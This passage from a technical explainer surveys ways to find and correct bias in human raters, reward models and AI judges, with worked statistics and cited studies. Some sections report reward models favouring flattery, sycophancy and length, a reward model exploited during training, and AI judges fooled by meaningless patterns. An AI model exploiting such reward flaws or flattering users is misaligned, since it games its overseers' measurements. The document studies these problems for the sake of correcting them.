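Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge shows how an error in one shared input can persist. He timed oil drops moving through air and calculated the charge using a figure for the air's viscosity that was too low, which made his result about 0.6 percent too low. The error became apparent around 1930, when physicists got a different value from X-ray measurements of crystals, which did not depend on the viscosity of air. New measurements of viscosity resolved most of the difference.

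## Which tests can expose a bias without an answer key?

The physicists who noticed Millikan's error did not know the electron's true charge, but they knew that two methods of measuring it should give the same value. A developer without an answer key can also use other knowledge to test for bias, but which biases remain hidden depends on the knowledge they choose.

| Test | What replaces the right answer | Biases it misses |
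|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | A feature that shouldn't affect the score | Biases about features nobody thought to change |
| Repetition | A judgment that shouldn't change between readings | Stable biases |
| Group comparison | A question that should mean the same to everyone | Biases that every group shares |
| A trained model's predictions | The assumption that most similar labels are right | Errors the model has learned |
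| Regression on features | A list of everything that affects the score | Biases about unlisted features |
| Changed conditions | A result that shouldn't depend on the apparatus | Biases present under all the conditions |
| Planted items | Known answers to similar items | Errors that occur only on harder items |

### Changing one feature that should not matter

Suppose 1,000 raters each compare a different pair of answers, where both answers have the same content but one uses more words. If length had no effect, the longer answer would win about half the time, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points. If 600 raters choose the longer answer, the result is 6.3 standard errors from an even split, which chance would almost never produce. If 60 out of only 100 raters chose it, the result would be two standard errors from an even split.

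The test requires knowing that the two answers in each pair are equally good, but not whether they are correct. It also requires many different pairs, because if all 1,000 raters judged the same pair, their choices would show that people prefer one of those two answers, but not that length is the reason.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each of 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other because comparing a rewrite with the original would have mixed the feature's effect with any unintended changes from rewriting. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models and three AI judges.

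The reward models chose the longer version 60.1 percent of the time, while the human majority chose it 33.7 percent of the time. The reward models chose the version with jargon 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent for the human majority. An even split is the right benchmark only if a change makes an answer neither better nor worse. Unnecessary jargon makes an answer worse, so a rate near 50 percent can still reflect a bias toward it. The AI judges chose the more flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

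The reward models also chose lists 89.5 percent of the time, but people liked lists about as much. Comparing the models' choices with people's can't show whether lists were better for these questions or whether people and reward models share a bias.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs, but this figure partly reflects noise in the human judgments. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate for the length pairs which implies that all three people made the same choice only about 16 percent of the time. Three coin flips would all match 25 percent of the time, although people could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity less likely. The majority verdict on any one of these pairs is therefore unreliable. The overall figure of 33.7 percent is more reliable because it combines about 100 pairs, with a standard error of about 5 points.

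The pairs were not perfectly matched either. In the researchers' example, the longer answer about exercise adds that people should do it for at least 30 minutes a day, which is new information.

To find where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the human comparisons used to train the models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4 percent of the time. Yet people disliked jargon when the answers were otherwise similar. One explanation is that jargon often accompanies better answers, so a reward model can learn to favor it even if raters don't. This happened with the word "AI" in the experiments by Hahm and colleagues.

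The researchers then retrained the reward models on pairs designed to break this association. They took human comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. They made 500 to 1,000 pairs for each feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
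|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The evidence that the reward models came to agree more closely with people is convincing only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models had not favored lists or agreement with the user more than people did, so training against those features may have overcorrected. GPT-4o also wrote both the training and test pairs, so the reward models may have learned to recognize its way of adding jargon or vagueness.

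Matched pairs can test only the features that someone thinks to change. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose features that might explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. The researchers added each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one, and a proposal passed if both edits moved the score in the predicted direction. At first 25 to 40 percent of proposals passed, rising to 38 to 48 percent after the researchers trained the language model on the results of such tests. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25 percent would pass, so many of the proposed explanations were probably wrong. Someone also has to decide whether a feature that passes is a bias or a real part of quality. *BiasScope* (2026) searches for unknown biases in AI judges in a similar way, drawing new candidates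 from the judges' explanations of their own mistakes.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes pairs of prompts that differ only in irrelevant demographic details. The reward model reacted to those details, and standard reinforcement learning made the trained model's answers depend on them more. The form of the test also mattered, because multiple-choice tests missed failures that appeared when the model wrote freely.

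### Asking the same question again

If a rater gives the same answer different scores on two occasions, at least one score contains an error, provided her standards haven't changed. Repeated items in PRISM and PluriHarms revealed many such differences. Raters should not know which items are repeats, or they may try to remember their earlier answers.

*When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) describes a small example in which one person rated 160 pairs of answers, plus eight concealed repeats. The person was much more consistent on some qualities than on others. Eight repeats give only a rough estimate, since even someone who changes their mind on nearly a third of pairs could match all eight. The paper also notes that repeats measure whether one person is consistent, not whether different people agree.

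Repeating a question with the answers in a different order can expose a position bias, because only position differs between the two versions. Exact repetition would miss any stable bias, so a rater who always chose the first answer would look perfectly consistent. In *One Bias After Another*, all five reward models favored some positions when the researchers moved the correct option around a list, with deviations of 2 to 28 percent.

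### Does a question mean the same to everyone?

Repetition also won't reveal that some raters take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean comforting. Researchers who design psychological tests call the missing property measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in every group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes it as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. A common model of a person's response to question $i$ is

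$$\text{response}_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i \times \text{trait} + \text{noise}_i$$

The trait is what the question is supposed to measure, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the response depends on it, and $\tau_i$ is the response when the trait is zero. If $\lambda_i$ differs between two groups, the same change in the trait changes their responses by different amounts. If only $\tau_i$ differs, one group gives higher responses at every level of the trait, so a difference in their average responses may not reflect a difference in the trait.

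One way to check for bias is to compare two groups' ratings on one question when their ratings on the others match. Suppose two groups rate answers for accuracy, clarity and helpfulness. Among answers that both groups consider equally accurate and clear, the first group scores warm answers 4 for helpfulness and plain answers 3, while the second group does the reverse. If warm and plain answers are equally common, both groups average 3.5, so comparing their averages would not reveal the difference. Researchers call this pattern differential item functioning.

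This method requires other questions that work the same way in both groups. If the groups also understood "accurate" differently, the matching would be wrong. The method also can't detect a bias that both groups share, such as a preference for confident wording.

When the groups do differ, what a developer should do depends on why. Ghafouri and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that personalized models may be appropriate if people have different values, but that developers should improve the question if people understand it differently. The scores alone may not show which is true, so the paper also suggests investigating how raters interpret the criteria.

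The same approach can compare AI raters with people. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used human ratings of hate speech to set the difficulty of each survey question, then placed AI raters on the resulting scale. It also examined whether the results depended on particular questions, their order, or the group a comment targeted. Such a scale can show that an AI rater is harsher than people, but it can't show whether people are too lenient.

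### Using a trained model to find wrong labels

A model can expose errors in the data that trained it, as GraphCast did with ERA5. A widely used method for finding wrong labels in this way is confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues introduced in *Confident Learning* (2019). It has four steps:

1. Train a model on part of the data and have it predict the rest, rotating the parts until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
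2. For each category, calculate the average probability that the model gives to that category among items with that label. A prediction counts as confident if it reaches this average.
3. Count how many items with each label the model confidently assigns to each category. After rescaling, these counts estimate how often each true category receives each label.
4. Use the estimates to calculate the total number of wrong labels, and flag that many items, starting with those whose given label looks least likely compared with the best alternative.

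For example, a photo labeled "dog" would be near the top of the list if the model gave it a 10 percent chance of showing a dog and an 85 percent chance of showing a wolf.

The method assumes that the chance of a particular wrong label depends only on an item's true category. Labelers may mistake wolves for dogs more often than for trucks, but the method assumes they are equally likely to make each mistake with every wolf. Real errors often violate this assumption. For example, labelers are probably more likely to call a wolf a dog if it is on a leash.

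Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten widely used datasets. Five crowdworkers checked each flagged item, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. On average, they confirmed 51 percent of the flags. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they confirmed 2,916 of 5,440. The average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3 percent, and could be higher because nobody checked the unflagged items.

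On ImageNet items whose labels crowdworkers had corrected, larger networks matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. A more capable model can therefore be worse at finding errors, because it learns the labelers' habits better.

An audit of document labels found that confident learning missed most of the wrong or doubtful ones. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, examined 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, each labeled with one of 16 categories such as "letter" or "memo". Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every label against written criteria. In the 40,000-page test set, they judged 11.8 percent of labels wrong or doubtful. Estimates from confident learning ranged from 2 to 6 percent wrong, depending on the model. The method flagged only 10.5 to 22.8 percent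 of the labels the volunteers had judged wrong or doubtful, and the most accurate of the 11 models caught the fewest.

Larson and Leach attribute this to errors that recur in the same direction in both the training and test data. About 84 percent of the pages relabeled from "letter", for example, were memos. Similarly, a placeholder page reading "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" belongs to none of the 16 categories but is usually labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set. Comparing labels with predictions would therefore flag the 11 pages with other labels and miss the 43 labeled "advertisement", although all 54 labels are wrong.

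The audit's standard is open to some dispute because the dataset's creators never defined the categories. Larson and Leach wrote the criteria themselves, and they describe the boundary between letters and memos as often unclear. But confident learning also missed most of the errors in clearer categories. It caught only 5 percent of the wrong labels on pages marked "email".

### Which features predict the score?

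Another approach is to list many features of each answer and use regression to estimate how much each one contributes to the score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for a public reward model trained partly on hh-rlhf. GPT-4 Turbo marked 19 features of the answers in the dataset's 160,800 pairs. Two were "target" features that the training was supposed to reward, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive tone, which it could reward by accident. The researchers then fitted

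$$r(t) = \alpha + \sum_f \beta_f\, x_f(t) + \text{error}$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward for text $t$, $x_f(t)$ is 1 if the text has feature $f$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is a separate constant for each prompt. The coefficient $\beta_f$ estimates how many points feature $f$ adds to the reward when the other listed features stay the same.

The coefficient for harmlessness was 2.09, with rewards ranging from −8.5 to 6.2. It was −0.85 for an earlier version of the reward model that had not been trained on hh-rlhf. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training had apparently shifted the reward toward the intended features, but eloquence still increased it.

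These estimates can mislead if an important feature is missing from the list. If eloquent answers are also more accurate and the list omits accuracy, the coefficient for eloquence will include some of the value of accuracy. The effects of features that tend to occur together are also hard to separate, because the data contain few cases where one appears without the other. Sharma and colleagues warn that this may make some of their estimates of what raters prefer unreliable.

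Revel and colleagues therefore also changed some answers directly, using a language model to rewrite 1 percent of the pairs in a different style. Among the rewritten pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same, the reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74 to 71 percent. Of the stylistic features they examined, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected answer rose by 12 to 13 percent.

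Even before the rewriting, the reward model disagreed with the human choice on 26 percent of pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo's labels tended to contradict the human choice on these pairs too. The human raters may have been wrong, but the two AI models could also share an error. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that using one language model to assess another risks being circular.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) learned features from the data rather than listing them in advance. A small neural network described the difference between two answers using a few of 32 learned features. A language model then named each feature from examples, and a regression estimated its effect on raters' choices after adjusting for length. In Chatbot Arena, a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In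 hh-rlhf, by contrast, raters penalized answers that went along with violent or illegal requests.

A dataset can reveal whether raters prefer a feature only if the answers they compare differ in that feature. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, no analysis can show whether the raters favor formality. Movva and colleagues also note that the features they identify may not cause the raters' choices. Regression is therefore most useful for finding possible biases, which matched pairs can then test.

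### What physicists do

Physicists measuring an unknown constant have no answer key, so they look for systematic errors by changing things that should not affect the result, such as the detector, the temperature or the direction of a magnetic field. If the result changes by more than random error can explain, it depends on the apparatus. Larson and Leach did something similar by swapping the software that reads text from scanned pages. With the same model architecture, accuracy changed by 4.1 to 8.3 points, far more than the 0.19 to 0.82 points gained between successive versions of one well-known model. A stable result is less conclusive, because all the versions of the apparatus may share a fault.

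Blind analysis guards against the temptation to stop checking once a result matches the accepted value. Physicists who use it hide the result from themselves until they have settled every step of the analysis. In the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, two people outside the collaboration set the experiment's clock to a secret frequency. The researchers could analyze their data but could not calculate the final value until they learned the frequency. Blinding removes the influence of the analysts' expectations but does not correct errors caused by a faulty detector.

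AI researchers can similarly blind their raters by hiding which model wrote an answer or which result would support a hypothesis. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looked for test questions that unexpectedly favored some families of models over others. It kept those that ranked in the top 20 percent for this effect in each of two halves of the data, which only 4 percent of questions would do by chance. Two AI annotators, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, then described the content of these questions and of comparison questions without knowing which were which. The two models are closely related, and blinding would not have removed any biases they shared.

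Physicists also draw up an uncertainty budget, a list of everything that could make a result wrong and by how much. Some entries come from repeated readings. Others come from calibration certificates, separate experiments or expert judgment, because repetition would not reveal them. If the sources of error are unrelated, the combined uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots}$$

In an invented example, 10,000 comparisons show that people prefer one model's answers 60 percent of the time, with an uncertainty of 0.5 percentage points from random error. Trials with other instructions suggest an uncertainty of 2 points from the wording, trials in reversed order suggest 1 point from position, and the developer estimates 3 points from the choice of raters. The combined uncertainty is $\sqrt{0.25 + 4 + 1 + 9}$, or about 3.8 points. Collecting a million comparisons would reduce it only to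 about 3.7, so an uncertainty budget like this one can keep a developer from paying for data that won't help. A budget can't include an effect nobody has thought of, and past measurements of the speed of light suggest that experts underestimate the effects they do include.

### Planting items with known answers

A developer can also mix questions with known answers into the ordinary work and count the mistakes. This measures bias directly, including biases that all the raters share, but only on those questions.

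*One Bias After Another* tested reward models on questions with known answers. Adding an expression of uncertainty, such as "I'm not entirely sure", to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. Another test added a user's wrong suggestion only to questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself. The five reward models then favored the wrong answer on 24 to 63 percent of the questions. The paper acknowledges that most of its tests cover only tasks with verifiable answers, although many important tasks have none.

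Developers can test raters by planting questions whose answers they already know. These questions are usually easy to check, so raters may make different mistakes on the rest of the work. Suppose raters err on 2 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard ones, and a tenth of the real work is hard. Their overall error rate is 7.8 percent. But if all 500 planted questions are easy, the developer will estimate an error rate of about 2 percent, with a standard error of only 0.6 points. The planted questions also wouldn't reveal that the majority is wrong on the hard ones.

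Planted questions work better when they are hard for raters but not for the person who prepares them. An expert might spend a day establishing the answer to a question that raters get three minutes to judge, or an engineer might insert a subtle fault into a working program. The developer should check whether raters can recognize the planted items, since they may take more care when they know they are being tested. But an inserted fault may be easier or harder to find than a model's own faults, and nobody can plant a question that even experts cannot answer.

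## What can be done about a bias once it is found?

A developer who has found a bias can correct the reward, the training loss, or the statistics computed from the biased readings. The developer can also change the instrument itself.

| Response | What the developer must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a statistic | The instrument's error rates on the answers in question | Error rates measured on other answers may not apply |
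| Correct the training loss | How often each true category receives each label | The estimates may be wrong, or the model may memorize its labels |
| Correct the reward | Which feature is biased, and how much reward it deserves | The correction may overshoot or strengthen another bias |
| Change the instrument | What causes the error | The new instrument may have biases of its own |

### Recovering a true rate from a biased one

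Suppose an AI judge marks 60 percent of a model's answers as correct. Its sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, is 0.9. Its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects, is 0.7. The observed rate combines the right answers it accepts with the wrong ones it fails to reject:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate})(1 - \text{specificity})$$

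Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example, this is 0.3/0.6, so 50 percent of the answers are right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the direction of the bias depends on how accurate the judged model is. The judge in this example overrates models that are less than 75 percent accurate and underrates more accurate ones.

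The denominator is Youden's index, $J$. Dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator. A 3-point error becomes 5 points when $J$ is 0.6 and 30 points when $J$ is 0.1.

This makes it risky to measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates increased the false deficit to 33.0 points. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the 95 percent interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

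Correction is also difficult when the event being measured is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. The study measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs and assumed they held for 65,704. It estimated the specificity at 0.968 from three mistakes in 94 pairs. With the measured rates, an observed rate of 5 percent becomes about 2 percent after correction, but if the specificity were 0.95, the corrected rate would be zero.

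The formula can't recover errors that a judge never reports. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that found no defects in a batch of work by an AI agent, although human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed defect rate is zero, the formula gives a corrected rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's specificity.

### Combining many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

A developer who draws the trusted labels at random from the answers under evaluation can use them to estimate directly how many of those answers are right, as well as how often the judge errs. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, presents a method that uses both kinds of information. To estimate a simple percentage, the method takes the judge's rate on all the answers and subtracts the judge's average error on the trusted sample.

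Suppose the judge above marks 60 percent of 10,000 answers as correct, and people carefully check a random sample of 200. They find that the judge wrongly accepted 30 answers and wrongly rejected 10, so it counted 20 too many as correct. Since 20 is 10 percent of the sample, the corrected estimate is 10 points lower, at 50 percent. This estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the judge is, as long as the sample is random and the people label it correctly.

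A poor judge can still add so much noise that the trusted labels would do better alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{trusted rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on all} - \text{judge's rate on the trusted sample})$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, so the developer can choose the weight that gives the least uncertainty. The table applies formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to the example.

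| Method | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 200 trusted labels alone | 3.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | 3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight (0.61) | 2.8 points |

Matching the last row with trusted labels alone would take about 316 of them. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is worse than ignoring the judge, because it uses the trusted labels only to estimate error rates. Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

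The Rogan-Gladen formula has an advantage when the trusted labels come from a different set of answers. Suppose people had checked an easier set, with 75 percent of answers right. The judge would wrongly accept 7.5 percent of that set and wrongly reject another 7.5 percent, so its errors would cancel out on average. Prediction-powered inference would then leave the estimate at 60 percent, while the Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 50 percent. The formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets, which Fiedler's biology example shows is not always true.

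Lee and colleagues also worked out when a Rogan-Gladen estimate is more precise than one from the same number of trusted labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be more than about 85 percent accurate for this to hold. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### Correcting the training loss

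A corrected percentage doesn't show which labels are wrong, but a developer can build the same equation into training. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call one version "forward" correction. The model estimates the probability $q$ that an X-ray shows a fracture. Before comparing this with the label, training converts it into the probability that a labeler would write "fracture":

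$$P(\text{label is "fracture"}) = \text{sensitivity} \times q + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - q)$$

In the earlier example, labelers missed 40 percent of fractures and never reported one that wasn't there, so they labeled only 42 percent of a certain kind of image as showing a fracture. With the correction, the model fits these labels best when $0.6q = 0.42$, where $q$ is its estimate of the chance that such an image shows a fracture. This gives $q = 0.7$, which is the true chance.

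A wrong estimate of the labelers' error rate shifts the model's decisions. If the developer believed that labelers missed only 20 percent of fractures, the model would learn probabilities three-quarters as high as the true ones. It would then answer "no fracture" for images with a true fracture probability between 50 and 67 percent. If the developer believed that labelers missed 60 percent, the model would report fractures in images with a true probability between 33 and 50 percent.

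"Backward" correction changes the loss instead of the prediction. In this example, the loss for a "fracture" label would be 1.67 times the usual loss for "fracture" minus 0.67 times the usual loss for "no fracture". On average, this equals the loss that correct labels would give, but the negative weight can make training unstable.

With more categories, the error rates form a confusion matrix. Patrini and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong matrix on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They relabeled 60 percent of each category as one similar category. Forward correction with the true matrix reached 68.4 percent accuracy, almost the same as with clean labels. With a matrix estimated from the noisy labels, accuracy was 15.9 percent, slightly below the 17.1 percent without any correction. Each figure comes from a single run.

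They suggest that there were too few images per category for a good estimate. A more basic problem here is that the estimator assumes that the images a network most confidently assigns to a category belong there. If 60 percent of beavers have the label "dolphin" and only 40 percent of dolphins do, the images the network most confidently labels "dolphin" will be beavers.

Correcting for label errors can fail even when the true matrix of error rates is known. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) gave networks the exact rates and found that accuracy rose early in training, then fell back to the uncorrected level. The correction works on averages over many similar items, but a large network can memorize each item's label. Training a simple classifier on features learned without labels, and blending pairs of training images, raised accuracy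 from 42.9 to 82.5 percent when 90 percent of CIFAR-10's labels were noisy. On a million real clothing photographs, however, the same approach scored 61.9 percent, below the 69.8 percent for ordinary forward correction.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) adapted loss correction to reinforcement learning. The method estimates how often a reward model is wrong, then uses those rates to correct the training updates. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming. The method assumes that the reward model's errors are random among correct answers and among incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi reported that loss correction failed when wrong answer keys matched the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

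### Correcting the reward

The simplest reward correction subtracts points for length. A more flexible method fits a curve to the relation between reward and length, then subtracts the curve's value from the reward. When Lamparth and colleagues tested this method on five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to a set of general prompts.

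Training, however, compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newest reward models now gave higher scores to shorter answers. For three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original one. A correlation across prompts partly reflects which prompts call for long answers, so removing it can distort the comparison between two answers to one prompt.

*One Bias After Another* instead edits a reward model's internal activity. The researchers averaged the activity for long correct answers and for short correct answers, and took the difference as a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from the activity $\mathbf{h}$ for each new answer:

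$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

*One Bias After Another* reports that this reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position, with little loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. It did not work well for sycophancy or for preferences between language models' writing styles, which no single direction seems to capture.

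A developer can also change how much each training comparison counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each comparison affected a reward model's performance on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the length and formatting of right and wrong answers. They then reweighted the comparisons accordingly and retrained the model.

| Right answer's style compared with the wrong answer's | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
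|---|---|---|
| Longer or more heavily formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| The same | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Shorter or more plainly formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The reward model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content, since its accuracy fell slightly when the styles matched. Its accuracy also fell by 1.4 points on a second benchmark, which had not guided the reweighting. The first version did much worse on safety prompts that the model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this decline to a small group of training comparisons and confirmed the cause by removing them.

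### Does removing one bias strengthen another?

*Reward Bias Substitution*, published in May 2026, argues that penalizing one feature can push a model toward another feature. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a leading public reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four models at each setting.

| Measurement | No penalty | 8-point penalty |
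|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and any change in sycophancy wasn't statistically significant. RLHF without a penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the harm.

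It is less clear that optimization pressure moved from length to confidence. Reward models often prefer confident answers, as the theory requires, but deleting "I'm not sure, but" also shortens an answer, so the length penalty may have rewarded overconfidence directly. Accuracy also fell by 15 points, much more than confidence rose, possibly because the answers left out useful reasoning. Repeating the experiment with a reward model that doesn't favor confidence would help separate these explanations.

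Either way, a test on a fixed set of answers would have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues proved that such a test can give identical results whether a correction succeeds, overshoots or strengthens another bias, even if the test includes the true value of every answer, because the result of training also depends on the starting model. Suppose one model's answers are half short and confident and half long and hesitant, and another's are half short and hesitant and half long and confident. If a correction gives short answers a one-point advantage, training at $\beta = 1$ raises their share from 50 to 73 percent in both models. Under the same reward, the share of confident answers rises to 73 percent in the first model and falls to 27 percent in the second.

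Biases are linked often enough that correcting one could worsen another in practice. In a study of 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophancy, but an experiment with such a penalty found no clear increase.

None of the 30 published corrections the team surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve did improve the trained model's results, but their evaluations didn't track other biases. The team recommends optimizing against the corrected reward from at least two starting models, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, though a bias that nobody measures could still grow. A penalty on sycophancy, such as the one Shapira and colleagues derived, would need the same test.

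### Changing the instrument

A better instrument keeps an error out of the data. Designing one requires knowing the error's cause but not its exact size. The benefits are easiest to measure for automatic checkers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi review, one mathematics checker wrongly rejected answers that were equivalent to the reference answers, and differences in spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of these rejections. In another study, correcting wrong rejections during training raised the model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

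The type of AI judge can matter too. Gupta and Joshi report that judges that write out a verdict were fooled by simple meaningless patterns in up to 78 percent of cases, while judges that directly output a classification resisted these patterns. But a judge that resists one kind of attack may still be vulnerable in other ways. Another reward model withstood deliberate attacks and was still exploited during training.

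The most direct evidence for human raters comes from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* experiment described earlier. Guidelines and task descriptions made the annotators' labels more useful for training a reward model, and search engines and AI models helped further. The AI models may have contributed their own biases along with useful facts. Because the guidelines came with other information, the experiment doesn't show how much clarifying the questions would help on its own.

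The case for giving raters more time is weaker, because Hosking and colleagues didn't test whether extra time reduces raters' bias toward confident wording. A trial could randomly assign raters three or fifteen minutes to check the same answers and compare how many errors each group misses. Extra time might not help with facts that raters have no evidence to check.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters favor answers that share their own misconceptions. If so, having different people write the prompts and rate the answers might reduce sycophancy. To test this, a developer could randomly assign answers about false beliefs to be rated by either the prompt's writer or someone else. Detecting a drop from 60 to 55 percent in how often raters prefer the answer that agrees with the false belief would take about 1,500 independent comparisons in each group. However, another rater may not know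 what the writer wanted, so this separation suits factual questions better than personal advice.

Better sensors can reduce errors that statistical corrections leave in place. Subtracting a group's average error from its oximeter readings doesn't remove their extra scatter. Using the best of the five devices that Martin and colleagues tested, rather than the worst, would give far fewer falsely reassuring readings without classifying patients by race. Similarly, OpenAI could make the robot hand's depth easier to judge without knowing how often raters had misjudged it.

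### Spending a small budget of trusted labels

Trusted labels can be more useful for training a model than for correcting other labels. Patrini and colleagues had a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels and 50,000 with clean ones.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A million unreliable labels, uncorrected | 68.9% |
| A million unreliable labels, forward correction | 69.8% |
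| 50,000 clean labels only | 75.2% |
| Forward correction, then training on the clean labels | 80.4% |

The correction itself added less than a point. The experiments did not include training on the uncorrected labels and then the clean ones, so the final result doesn't show how much the correction contributed. A developer with only 200 trusted labels could not expect to train a good classifier on them and would probably learn more by using them for measurement.

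For prediction-powered inference, the labels should be a random sample of the answers under evaluation. For the Rogan-Gladen formula, the developer can choose how many right and wrong answers to include. If a model is nearly always wrong, most of the labels should go to wrong answers, because the judge's sensitivity hardly affects the result. In the example with a true rate of 50 percent, the best division of 200 labels is about 121 wrong answers and 79 right ones. An even split is almost as good, with a standard error of 4.6 points instead of 4.5.

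It makes sense to look for individual errors among items on which judges disagree, but not only there. The nine-judge panel that Kohli studied reached a wrong majority verdict on 280 of 1,000 items, and about 29 of those verdicts were unanimous, so checking only disputed items would have missed them. If the developer checks disputed items more often than others, each result needs a weight that reflects its chance of selection. Otherwise, the sample will exaggerate the overall error rate.

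### Corrections that expire

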